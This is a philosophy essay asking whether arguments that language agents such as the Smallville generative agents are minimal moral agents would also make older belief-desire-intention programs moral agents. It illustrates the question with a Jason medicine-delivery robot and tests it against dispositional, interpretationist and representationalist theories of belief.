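# Do Older Belief-Desire-Intention Programs Undermine the Case That Language Agents Are Moral Agents?

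## The argument that language agents are moral agents, and the objection to it

A language agent is a computer program that runs a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, in a loop with stored text and some means of acting. The stored text usually records what has happened so far, the program's goal and its plan for reaching it. Some philosophers argue that such text amounts to beliefs and desires. If so, it seems only a small further step to claim that language agents act in the full sense of the word, and that those whose actions help or harm people are already moral agents of a modest sort.

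Software with stored beliefs and goals long predates LLMs, though. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs keep explicit data structures for beliefs, goals and adopted plans, and choose their actions by a fixed cycle over them. Researchers worked on them from the late 1980s, and *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey page, credits their formal statement to a 1995 paper by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. Few people ever called these programs moral agents. If the argument about language agents also implies that BDI programs are moral agents, it may prove too much.

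Suppose a clinic puts a BDI program in charge of a vaccine refrigerator that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The program's belief base, the store of facts it currently treats as true, contains the logical atom `temperature(fridge, 9)`. One of its goals is `usable(vaccines)`. The program searches its plan library, a set of plans that programmers wrote in advance, and runs one that fits the situation. The plan starts the backup compressor and messages the nurse on duty. The clinic later replaces the program with a language agent. One of the agent's text files contains the sentence "The refrigerator reads 9 °C" and another contains "Keep the vaccines usable". The software passes both sentences to an LLM, which returns a plan to start the backup compressor and message the nurse, and the software carries out the plan.

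The two systems do the same job, hold the same information and take the same steps, and if either fails, patients may get useless vaccines. Anyone who thinks the stored sentences make the language agent a moral agent has to explain why the stored atoms did not make its predecessor one.

### Agents and moral agents

In computing, "agent" is used loosely for software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step control. Philosophers use the word more strictly, for something whose behaviour comes from its own ends and its own picture of how things are. A falling rock does not act in this sense, and neither does a leg when a doctor taps the knee. The term "language agent" uses the computing sense, so the argument has to establish, among other things, that language agents are also agents in the philosophical sense.

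A moral agent is something that can itself act rightly or wrongly and may be answerable for what it does. Unlike a person, a storm that kills people cannot have done wrong. Stricter definitions also include the agent's reasons for acting. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency in nearly the same way.

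A minimal moral agent meets the lowest defensible conditions for moral agency, without full human responsibility. Small children are a rough example. A four-year-old who pinches her brother does something wrong, and her parents tell her so, but nobody blames her as they would an adult. What the lowest defensible conditions are is disputed, and much of what follows depends on the answer. A moral patient is something that others can wrong or harm in a way that matters morally. Whether language agents are moral patients is a separate question, not considered here.

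### How a language agent works

An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text. It keeps no record of past events and has no standing projects. A language agent supplies both from outside the LLM. The example philosophers discuss most is Smallville, a small simulated town. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 characters there and had a version of GPT-3.5 produce what each of them did and said over two days of game time. That LLM is long out of date, but the philosophical argument still describes this architecture.

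Each character has a memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain English sentences. The list begins with a one-paragraph biography that the researchers wrote and split into single statements: John Lin runs a pharmacy, he loves his family, he knows his neighbour Yuriko well. As the simulation runs, the software adds a sentence for each thing the character perceives, such as an empty refrigerator.

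The list soon grows too long for the LLM to process at once, so the software scores every record on three criteria and gives the LLM only the highest-scoring ones.

- Recency decays exponentially, by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the record.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the LLM supplies when the record enters the list. Cleaning the room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8.
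- Relevance is the closeness in meaning between the record and the matter at hand, which the software computes by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.

The software rescales each count to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with equal weight:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Two further processes write new sentences into the list, one of which the researchers call reflection. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software sends the LLM the character's latest 100 records and asks which general questions they could answer. It then gathers the records relevant to those questions, asks the LLM for conclusions, and stores the conclusions with pointers to the evidence. For example, from records of a student named Klaus reading and making notes, the LLM concluded that Klaus is dedicated to his research.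 Reflection changes what the character does next. Without it, Klaus chose to spend a free hour with Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew, whereas with it he chose Maria, who also does research.

The other process is planning. For each day the LLM writes an outline in five to eight parts, then breaks it down into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the LLM had Klaus eat lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1, because lunch was plausible at each of those times taken alone. At every time step the software also prompts the LLM to determine whether the newest observation calls for a reaction, and if it does, the LLM rewrites the rest of the plan.

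In the best-known result, the characters organized a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold the party at the cafe, and wrote into Maria's biography that she had a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the event. Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the cafe, and Maria invited Klaus. Twelve characters besides Isabella heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to come.

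Park and colleagues did not offer any of this as proof of agency. In a footnote, they compare the characters to animated Disney figures and warn that their behaviours "do not imply genuine agency". The main experiment measured believability. One hundred people ranked interview answers from the characters, and the full system scored 29.89 on a rating scale, against 21.21 for a version that had no access to the memory stream. The stored text therefore affects the answers, as the philosophical argument requires, but the raters were not asked whether the system producing them is an agent.

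Later designs still centre on text but store it in more places. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare LLM-based agents with their predecessors and list the usual parts. A profile states the agent's role. Short-term memory is the context window, the text the LLM can read at once. Long-term memory sits outside the model, as a library of skills, a record of past attempts or a collection of documents that the software searches. A plan may be a simple chain of sub-tasks or a tree of alternatives that allows backtracking, and the LLM revises it after feedback from the environment, people or its own critique. Tools let the agent search the web, run code and operate other programs.

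An agent of 2026 thus typically holds its goal in the instructions that accompany each call to the LLM, its current plan in text that the LLM wrote and can rewrite, and its lasting memory in files or a database. The neural network does not change as the agent works. In an example from Bădică and colleagues, an LLM that is told Google has a new chief executive can use the fact while the sentence remains in its context, but its underlying picture of who runs Google does not change. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, likewise notes that much of what LLMs pick up from users is limited to one context window, or to one user's account if the system has a memory.

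However, the network does contain general knowledge, which can affect what an agent says about particular people and things. In Smallville, the character Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the man who wrote *Wealth of Nations*, a claim that did not come from any record in her memory stream. An account that equates a language agent's beliefs with its stored sentences will miss such cases.

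### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. If a system has stored states that track how the world is, and stored states that set ends, and the two together cause what the system does, then they are beliefs and desires.
2. Language agents have such states.
3. Whatever acts on its beliefs and desires is an agent.
4. An agent that acts on morally weighty matters is a minimal moral agent.
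5. Some language agents act on morally weighty matters.
6. So some language agents are minimal moral agents.

This argument is reconstructed from published work by people with different aims. *AI Wellbeing*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, supports the first two steps. It proposes that the best candidate for a language agent's believing something is having a sentence to that effect in its memory stream, and that the best candidate for its desiring something is having a sentence there of the form "You desire that...". It reviews the leading theories of belief and desire and finds that, on most of them, language agents can have both.

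Their main example is Isabella's party. They say the agent met every resident of Smallville and invited them all, but Park and colleagues counted only twelve who had heard of the party, out of 24 possible guests. This error does little harm, since the argument needs only a disposition to bring the party about, which the simulation does show. Another detail from Smallville is a bigger problem. When an interviewer asked about the party, the agent Tom answered that he was unsure whether there was one, then added that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The software had retrieved one record and missed another. Stored sentences affect what a language agent does only when the retrieval step finds them, so the second premise holds somewhat unevenly for these systems. But people forget things too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

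Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, and that people may therefore owe them some consideration. That would make language agents moral patients, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not argue that they are moral agents. They are cautious even about wellbeing, claiming only that the thesis deserves significant probability. In another essay, they use the same account of stored beliefs and desires to argue that language agents are easier to understand and to align with human aims than other AI systems, and so less likely to cause a catastrophe.

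Porter (2024) goes further on different grounds, claiming in *Moral Agency in Silico* that LLMs can have the functional capacities of moral agency. The paper relies on Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that a system without consciousness can be a moral agent if it pursues goals, responds to reasons and decides on ethical grounds. Porter concludes that LLMs count as "partial moral agents" in that framework. However, this argument is about the LLM itself and rests mainly on its response to reasons, with no role for a store of beliefs and goals.

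In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela (2025) considers systems closer to the language agents at issue, namely LLMs combined with memory, planning and execution units. He concludes that they have free will in a functional sense because they meet three conditions: intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over their actions. Functional free will still falls short of moral agency, but a press report on his work, *If AI has free will, who's responsible when things go wrong?*, moves directly to the suggestion that responsibility might pass from the programmers to the AI. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* notes that people now describe LLMs as moral agents, and objects that responsibility requires commitments which such systems do not make.

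The third premise is familiar from the philosophy of action, where many writers take an action to be behaviour that an agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. The fourth premise takes the argument from action to moral agency, and it has the least support. Porter holds that moral agency requires responsiveness to reasons. Semler, who is sympathetic to the idea that moral agents could lack consciousness, lists four necessary capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Having beliefs and desires and being in charge of something important guarantees at most the first of these.

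### The objection

The objection is a reductio ad absurdum, meaning that the argument's general principles lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Premises 1, 3 and 4 mention no particular technology, so they apply to anything that meets their terms. The other two premises are about language agents, but they also hold for BDI programs. A BDI program has stored states that track the world and stored states that set ends, and together these cause what it does. A clinic could also give such a program a morally weighty job. By the same three principles, then, some BDI programs are minimal moral agents. If they are not, at least one of the principles is false, and the argument for language agents loses its support.

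A principle overgenerates if it counts things it should leave out, and defenders of machine minds have already faced milder forms of this worry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether their view attributes wellbeing to too many things, including self-driving cars. They answer that behaviour varies in complexity, and that language agents are near the human end of the range while self-driving cars are far from it. Shevlin describes LLMs as "minimal cognitive agents" with limited belief-like and desire-like states, which is a claim about minds and not about morality. He worries that the same reasoning would also apply to a chess computer, but answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern one game, while an LLM's cover almost everything that people can put into words.

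BDI programs challenge the argument more strongly than either of these cases. When we say a chess computer believes its queen is in danger, we are interpreting its behaviour, and a sceptic can reject the interpretation. A BDI program has one component that stores what it takes to be true, another that stores its goals, and a procedure that uses both to choose actions. This is very nearly the description in premise 1. *Agents and Philosophy* calls much of what language agents attempt a reinvention of BDI ideas, and Bădică and colleagues agree that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for an old field. They also see a fundamental difference, however, because programmers explicitly wrote the older agents' beliefs, goals and plans, whereas an LLM-based agent's behaviour comes mostly from what the network learned in training. A defender of the argument could plausibly appeal to this difference,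 but would still have to show that it matters for moral agency, since a difference in engineering need not.

Even if the objection succeeds, language agents might be moral agents on some other ground. The objection also depends on the judgement that BDI programs are not moral agents. People have long said nothing about the moral agency of these programs, but this is only indirect evidence for that judgement, since people may have been wrong or may never have considered the question. A defender or critic could reply in four ways.

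- **Deny that the cases are alike:** the states of a BDI program only look like beliefs and desires, while those of a language agent really are.
- **Add a condition:** moral agency takes something beyond beliefs, desires and weighty matters, and language agents have it where BDI programs do not.
- **Accept the result for both:** some BDI programs were minimal moral agents all along, and the status is humbler than it sounds.
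- **Deny it for both:** neither kind of system is a moral agent, whatever beliefs and desires it may have.

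## How a belief-desire-intention program works

The vocabulary of BDI programs comes from philosophy. One familiar account explains an action by a belief and a desire: a woman opens the refrigerator because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that this account leaves out intentions, which he understood as commitments to plans and which have a role of their own. Someone who has decided to take the 8:10 train tomorrow stops weighing it against the bus, turns down a breakfast that would clash with it, and starts thinking about how to reach the station. She could want to get to town just as much without doing any of this.

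Computer scientists took up the idea because programs, like people, have limited time to work out what to do. *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, explains that Bratman's account divides practical reasoning into deliberation, which is deciding what to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to achieve it. In software, the second step is usually choosing a ready-made plan.

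Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced the first influential belief-desire-intention system, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), in 1987 at the research institute SRI International. PRS paired a database of facts with a library of written procedures. It alternated between choosing procedures and carrying them out, rather than computing a complete plan before acting. Rao and Georgeff (1991) then gave the approach a logic in which intention has equal status with belief and desire, and Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, connected the logic to working software. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language that captures the main features of PRS. Its best-known implementation is Jason, an interpreter written in Java for an extended version of the language. In *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, Bordini and Hübner set out formal rules for parts of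 Jason's behaviour and report more than 500 downloads a month and its use for teaching in 15 countries.

### Why the program has three kinds of state

Rao and Georgeff argue for beliefs, desires and intentions with the example of a program that assigns landing times to aircraft approaching an airport. The program gets wind readings from only some of the aircraft, at some places and times. Because each reading is partial, it has to keep a record and update it, and this record is its beliefs. It also has several objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while maximizing runway use, and it may not be able to meet them all. Information about the objectives and their payoffs makes up its desires.

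The argument for giving the program intentions is that conditions such as the wind can change while it is still calculating or halfway through a landing sequence. A program that followed classical decision theory would recalculate the best course after every change, and its answer might be out of date by the time it finished. An ordinary program would run its chosen procedure to the end whatever changed. Rao and Georgeff propose that the program store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only now and then.

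This argument is entirely about what a program needs to keep up with its surroundings, not whether it has a mind. Rao and Georgeff also point out that a system can meet a specification in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without having a separate data structure for each. They keep the structures separate because this helps the system communicate with people or other software, and because they expect it to make systems easier to build, maintain and verify. Premise 1 of the argument for language agents depends on stored states that track the world and set ends. In BDI programs, anyone can open a file and point to such states, partly because separate structures are convenient for the programmers.

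### From payoffs to goal events

In Rao and Georgeff's theory, desires do involve evaluation. Rao and Georgeff start with a decision tree, a diagram in which some branching points are the system's choices and others are chance events, with a probability for each chance outcome and a payoff for each complete path. They remove the chance points one at a time, making a copy of the tree for each outcome, until every tree contains only choices and represents one way the world might be. The probabilities of these possible worlds go into the system's beliefs, the payoffs of the paths into its desires, and the best paths into its intentions.

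For an arriving aircraft, each possible wind speed at a given point on the route yields one world. The branches in that world are the speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft could fly. The desired paths are those on which the aircraft arrives at the assigned time, and the intended paths are the desired paths that do best on fuel consumption, aircraft performance and similar criteria.

The running program keeps little of this evaluation. Rao and Georgeff first reduce probabilities and payoffs to 0 or 1, so that the system either believes something or does not, and either desires it or does not. This gives them a logic that programmers can use to check a design in advance. But a program that reasoned by proving theorems in the logic might take unlimited time over each decision, which would make it useless for controlling aircraft. The belief base of their practical system therefore contains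 only simple facts about the present, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements. Plans contain the knowledge of how to get things done, and an intention is a stack of plans that the program has begun to carry out.

Not much is left of desire after this. Bordini and Hübner had to define it precisely, because Jason lets a program check its own desires as it runs. Slightly simplified, their definition is:

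Des(φ) ≡ ⟨+!φ, i⟩ ∈ E or Int(φ)

Here E is the set of events waiting to be processed, +!φ is the event of acquiring φ as a goal, and i is the intention, if any, that produced the event. Int(φ) means that φ is already a goal in one of the program's current intentions. A desire in Jason is thus either a request in a queue or one the program is already working on. It includes no record of how good φ would be, or why.

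Some dialects let the program do a little of the evaluating. According to de Silva and colleagues, goals can have utilities and deadlines in AgentSpeak(XL) and priorities in AgentSpeak(RT). Otherwise the programmers usually do the evaluating before the program runs. In the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, the plans for each aircraft include only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the preference for saving fuel comes from the programmers' choice of plans.

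### One turn of the cycle

An interpreter repeats the same short cycle for as long as the system runs. De Silva and colleagues say the cycle's basic steps have stayed largely constant through the history of BDI research, though designers have elaborated and interpreted them in various ways. In Jason's default mode, each agent starts a new cycle as soon as it finishes the last.

1. The interpreter collects percepts, which are logical atoms that sensors or other software supply.
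2. It revises the belief base, adding new atoms and deleting perceived ones that no longer hold.
3. Each change raises an event. If a door closes, the event might be `+shut(door4)`. Goals that arrive from users or from other programs join the same set of events.
4. The interpreter picks one event and finds the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches it. Matching is a comparison of symbols in which a variable can stand for anything: `+shut(D)` matches `+shut(door4)` with `D` standing for `door4`.
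5. Of the relevant plans it keeps the applicable ones, whose context (a condition in the head of the plan) follows from the belief base.
6. It selects one applicable plan and pushes it on an intention stack. An event from outside starts a new stack. If the event is a subgoal, a goal that arises as a step in some other plan, the new plan goes on top of that plan and the interpreter finishes it first.
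7. It picks one intention and executes one step of it, which may be an action, a change to the belief base or a new subgoal.
8. If an action fails, or a goal has no applicable plan, the interpreter raises a failure event, to which programmers can attach a plan of their own.

Bordini and Hübner define the applicable plans of step 5 as follows:

AppPlans(bs, R) = {(p, θ′∘θ) | (p, θ) ∈ R and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ′}

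R is the set of relevant plans, each paired with the substitution θ that made its trigger match the event. Ctxt(p) is the context of plan p, bs is the belief base, and ⊨ means "entails". The second substitution, θ′, fills in any variables left in the context. A relevant plan is applicable if some way of filling in those variables makes its context follow from the current belief base.

### A medicine-delivery robot

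Suppose a hospital uses a small robot to take medicines from the pharmacy to patients. A Jason program for it could be as short as this, with three beliefs, one goal and two plans:

```
// Beliefs
room(ana, 12).
room(ben, 14).
allergic(ben, penicillin).

// Goal
!deliver(penicillin, ana).

// Plans
@give
+!deliver(Drug, Patient)
   :  room(Patient, Room) & not allergic(Patient, Drug)
   <- go_to(Room);
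      hand_over(Drug, Patient).

@withhold
+!deliver(Drug, Patient)
   :  allergic(Patient, Drug)
   <- tell_pharmacist(Drug, Patient).
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. In each plan, the first line after the label is the trigger, the part after the colon is the context, and the part after the arrow is the body, which lists the steps to execute.

When the program starts, the goal enters the set of events as `+!deliver(penicillin, ana)`. Both plans have a trigger that matches it, with `Drug` standing for `penicillin` and `Patient` for `ana`, so both are relevant. The interpreter then checks their contexts. For the first plan, it finds `room(ana, 12)`, which makes `Room` 12, and no atom `allergic(ana, penicillin)`, so the context holds. The second plan requires that atom, so its context fails. The interpreter puts the first plan on a new intention stack and executes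 `go_to(12)`. The intention waits until the motor software reports success. The interpreter then resumes it and, in a later cycle, executes `hand_over(penicillin, ana)`. That was the last step, so the interpreter clears the intention.

The `not` in the first plan requires only that the belief base has no record of Ana being allergic to penicillin. If a clerk forgot to enter her allergy, the robot would deliver the drug. De Silva and colleagues say that BDI languages that support negation usually treat missing facts this way. Jason also has a stronger negation, and a more careful programmer could write `~allergic(Patient, Drug)`, which holds only if the belief base contains that negative fact.

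The pharmacy's computer then sends the robot a second goal, `deliver(penicillin, ben)`. Both plans are relevant again, but the atom `allergic(ben, penicillin)` rules out the first and allows the second. The robot stays where it is and messages the pharmacist. A nurse who did the same would be protecting Ben, and we might praise her for it. But the program has no belief that links penicillin to harm and no goal that concerns Ben's health. The programmer was concerned about patients with allergies and so put an allergy condition in the heads of both plans.

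In Ben's case, the interpreter clears the intention once the message has gone out, just as it did after Ana's delivery, and it treats the goal `deliver(penicillin, ben)` as dealt with although Ben received nothing. De Silva and colleagues distinguish goals "to do" from goals "to be". A goal to be describes a state of affairs, such as Ben having his medicine, and the program drops it when it comes to believe that this state holds. Jason, PRS and several other systems use goals to do, which call up a plan and are complete when the plan finishes. Languages such as GOAL and 2APL use goals to be, and programmers can get a similar effect in Jason through fixed patterns of plans.

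#### When the way is blocked

Suppose that on the way to Ana a fire door is shut, and the motor software reports that `go_to(12)` has failed. The interpreter raises the failure event `-!deliver(penicillin, ana)` and looks for a plan with a matching trigger. The program has none, so the interpreter discards the whole intention. Ana gets no medicine, the robot does not try again when the door opens, and nobody hears about it. As Bordini and Hübner explain, the lack of a failure plan counts in Jason as the programmer's decision that the program should not attempt the goal again. A programmer who wants persistence has to ask for it:

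```
-!deliver(Drug, Patient)
   <- .wait(60000);
      !deliver(Drug, Patient).
```

With this third plan the robot waits a minute (60,000 milliseconds) and adopts the goal afresh, for as long as the door stays shut.

Other BDI languages handle a blocked plan differently. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham describe a thirsty agent who goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds that it has sold out, though the shop has bottled water. AgentSpeak may drop the whole goal of quenching her thirst as soon as the soda plan cannot continue. CANPLAN, an earlier language Sardina helped design, may leave her waiting in the shop until someone delivers more soda. Their revised language, CANPLAN2, gives up a blocked plan only if another plan for the goal can run, so the agent buys water. Under that rule, the shut fire door would not by itself make the program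 give up Ana's delivery plan, because the only alternative, withholding the drug, does not apply to her.

These rules are crude versions of Bratman's commitment. BDI researchers distinguish three main strategies, which Sardina and Padgham define by when an agent gives up a goal. A blindly committed agent drops its goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops a goal that it believes is impossible, for example if Ana has left the hospital. An open-minded agent will drop a goal when the reason for it no longer holds, for example if the doctor has cancelled the prescription. Rao and Georgeff leave users to choose a strategy that suits the application. So the language and the programmers, not the program itself, determine when a BDI program gives up a goal.

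#### An event without a plan

On its next round the robot passes room 14, and its camera software reports that Ben is lying on the floor. The interpreter adds `on_floor(ben)` to the belief base and raises the event `+on_floor(ben)`. Neither plan has a matching trigger, so with Jason's default settings the interpreter discards the event and the robot continues its medicine round. The new atom stays in the belief base for as long as the camera reports it, but it does not affect what the robot does.

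Bordini and Hübner mention an extension that lets a program ask other agents for a suitable plan in such cases, but one of those agents must have a plan, normally because a programmer wrote it. A BDI program can also build new sequences of action by combining plans through subgoals, and programs in Sardina and Padgham's language can look ahead over several combinations before they start, but the plans they combine still come from the plan library. The robot could register the fall only because someone had connected the camera software to an atom called `on_floor`.

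### Two deployments

Ana and Ben are invented, but BDI programs have had practical uses, some with more at stake than one patient's treatment. The first major application of PRS was diagnosing faults in the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that turn the craft and adjust its position. The program held over 1,000 facts about the thrusters, more than 100 procedures, and over 25 further procedures for choosing among the others. Shuttle mission controllers wrote the procedures specific to the thrusters, and the developers tested the program on a simulator. Some accounts say that a version of it also monitored the thrusters of the shuttle *Discovery*. Rao and Georgeff list shuttle diagnosis among the uses of PRS and its successor dMARS, but they do not state whether the program ever ran during a flight.

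Rao and Georgeff give a fuller account of OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data. OASIS had one agent for each arriving aircraft, and others to sequence the landings, model the wind, coordinate the agents and check trajectories. Up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once. They worked out a landing order and sent directives to the airport's flow controllers, the staff who manage the stream of arrivals. The trials ran in parallel with normal operations, but Rao and Georgeff do not report how the system's advice compared with what the controllers did without it, so their paper is better evidence that a BDI program could work at this scale than that it worked well.

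The sequencing agent's main objective was to land all the aircraft safely and in the best order. It computed an order from the performance of the aircraft, the required distance between them, the wind, the runway assignments and a cost function. It then committed to that order single-mindedly, keeping to it until it believed that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer meet its assigned time. If the wind shifted but the aircraft could still arrive on schedule, the agent did not recompute the order, although classical decision theory calls for a new calculation after any such change.

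## Whether the argument also covers the older programs

Premise 1 is a claim about what beliefs and desires are, and philosophers disagree about that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore test language agents against each of the leading theories, and we can test the medicine-delivery robot the same way. Its program is short enough that we can fairly easily check what each theory implies about the robot and where a defender of the argument might try to exclude it.

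### Dispositions to act

According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so an observer must work out beliefs and desires together, from what someone does and would do in a range of circumstances. The theory does not require the believer to be conscious or to store anything.

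The robot seems to qualify. When the order for Ana comes in, it goes to room 12 and hands over penicillin, which would get the drug to Ana if she is there. If someone changed the stored fact to room 15, the robot would go there instead. So it apparently desires that Ana have penicillin and believes that she is in room 12. Its behaviour is also stable, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people often ascribe beliefs on the basis of stable patterns. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal agriculture, we say he believes that eating meat is wrong, without looking for a moment when he thought so.

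In Ben's case, the robot holds back the penicillin and messages the pharmacist, which does nothing for its only goal concerning Ben, that he get the drug. Its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to satisfy a desire only if it also wants patients not to receive drugs they are allergic to. The program stores no such goal, but on Stalnaker's theory the robot still has that desire, because it reliably acts in ways that prevent patients from receiving those drugs. This is less strange given that people also have many desires they have never put into words.

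The argument is weakest on whether the original program acts appropriately in a wide enough range of circumstances. When the fire door is shut, the program abandons Ana's order. Someone who wanted Ana to have her medicine would wait, look for another corridor or ask for help. However, Stalnaker's definition does not specify how wide the range has to be, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require little when they apply it. They say a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, could count as having beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. The robot does at least that much when it goes to a different room because Ana has moved.

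They write that all viable theories of this undemanding kind imply that language agents have beliefs and desires, and that many also imply that simpler systems without any natural-language output have them. The point about simpler systems is a passing remark in a paper about the wellbeing of language agents. But it is a good part of the objection to the argument about moral agency, and it comes from the people whose work supports premise 1.

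Some dispositional theories are more demanding. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so something with only the right behaviour and the right transitions between its internal states is at most a borderline believer. A language agent might reach that borderline, but the robot probably would not, because it has so few dispositions. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. The robot feels no pleasure, so on this theory it has no desires, and neither do language agents unless they are conscious.

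### Treating the robot as a believer

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes rational sense of its behaviour. In Donald Davidson's version, speech is central. Someone interpreting a stranger's utterances from scratch has to work out what the stranger means and believes at the same time. The robot's only utterance is a fixed message to the pharmacist, so an interpreter would have very little to go on, and Davidson's version probably leaves the robot out. It gives less reason to leave out BDI programs that hold conversations. *Lilobot* describes one that plays a child contacting a helpline, so that counsellors can practise.

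On Daniel Dennett's version, a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay that summarizes his main statement of the view, describes this stance and two others. From the physical stance, one predicts what something will do using the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designers meant it to. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them.

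The robot's four episodes make a small test. An observer who knows only the robot's purpose and the information it has might reason as follows.

| Event | Prediction from beliefs and desires | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| An order comes in for Ana | Takes the penicillin to room 12 | Takes the penicillin to room 12 |
| An order comes in for Ben | Withholds it and alerts someone | Withholds it and messages the pharmacist |
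| A fire door blocks the way to Ana | Waits, finds another way or reports the problem | Abandons the order |
| The camera shows Ben on the floor | Calls for help | Continues its round |

Two of the observer's four predictions are right. The observer could do better by attributing narrower desires to the robot. If the robot wants only to carry out its orders, we would expect it to ignore Ben's fall, but not to give up on Ana at a shut door without telling anyone. Anyone who reads the program's thirteen lines of code gets all four predictions right.

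As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Dennett's theory attributes beliefs to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact would. Otherwise, even thermometers might have beliefs. Reading the robot's code is therefore a fair alternative way to explain it, and by this test the robot does not have beliefs and desires.

However, the robot is a toy, and the programs for the shuttle and for Sydney airport were far larger. A flow controller in Sydney could not have read through the OASIS code while aircraft were approaching. But she could have predicted that the sequencing agent would keep its landing order after a small change in the wind, by treating it as wanting the aircraft down on time and believing that they could still make it. For programs of this size, the intentional stance works better than reading the code, at least when time is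 short.

It is not obvious that being in a hurry should matter. Dennett imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict human behaviour from physics alone. If comparison with rival methods determines who is a believer, then people are not believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in human behaviour. But if that pattern can be real even for observers who don't need it, a pattern in the robot's behaviour could be real too, however easy its code is to read. A defender of the argument could reply that what counts is how much a pattern simplifies. Dennett's patterns predict behaviour unusually well for how simple they are, whereas a full description of the robot's beliefs, goals and plans is about as long as its program. This seems the best reading of the proviso, and it excludes the robot but probably includes OASIS, because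 a few sentences about aims and information can replace a great deal of OASIS's code.

Another of Dennett's tests is how easily one could attach the system to something else. A thermostat's control mechanism, for example, would regulate the water in a tank just as well. The robot's program is nearly as easy to reuse. With other sensors and motors, the same two plans could carry spare parts around a factory, and `allergic(ben, penicillin)` would record that a certain machine cannot take a certain part. Dennett argues that such substitutions get harder as a system gains richer senses and more ways of behaving, because the system would detect the change and alter its own state in response. He finds no "magic moment" on the way from the simplest devices to people. On this view, the robot has minimal beliefs, and the useful question is how much more substantial a language agent's beliefs are.

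Reading a language agent's code reveals little about its behaviour, because the software that runs the loop is short and most of the behaviour depends on the billions of numbers in the LLM. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay, argues that the intentional stance is practically indispensable for evaluating LLMs by their behaviour. It contrasts them with standard software, which cannot learn from feedback and "change its mind" about how to do its task. Of the four theories, Dennett's thus gives a defender of the argument the clearest reason to treat language agents and the older programs differently.

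Part of the difference, though, is only that people can read the older programs and can't read language agents in the same way, and a method can be indispensable without being accurate. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents are not "normal agents", which can sustain coherent goals and adapt to new contexts, because they inherit the LLM's unpredictability and its tendency to make things up. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether the outputs of LLMs and the chatbots built on them are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, which they consider the crucial question. Behaviour in games suggests that they may be, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive.

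### Fodor's three conditions

According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini emphasize this view because probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of it. It is also the closest of the four theories to premise 1, which is about stored states. An abstract by Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon in PhAI (2025) gives a shorter version, on which having a belief or desire is a matter of having an internal representation with the appropriate content. A BDI program has many such representations, if its atoms have content at all.

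Jerry Fodor's version is more exacting. He holds that a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires if the states it describes meet three conditions:

1. They are semantically evaluable, which means that they can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The implicit generalizations of commonsense belief-desire psychology are largely true of them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that the Smallville agents meet these conditions. They remark that English is the language agents' version of Fodor's "language of thought", the sentence-like representations in which he believed people think. By the same reasoning, the robot's language of thought is AgentSpeak.

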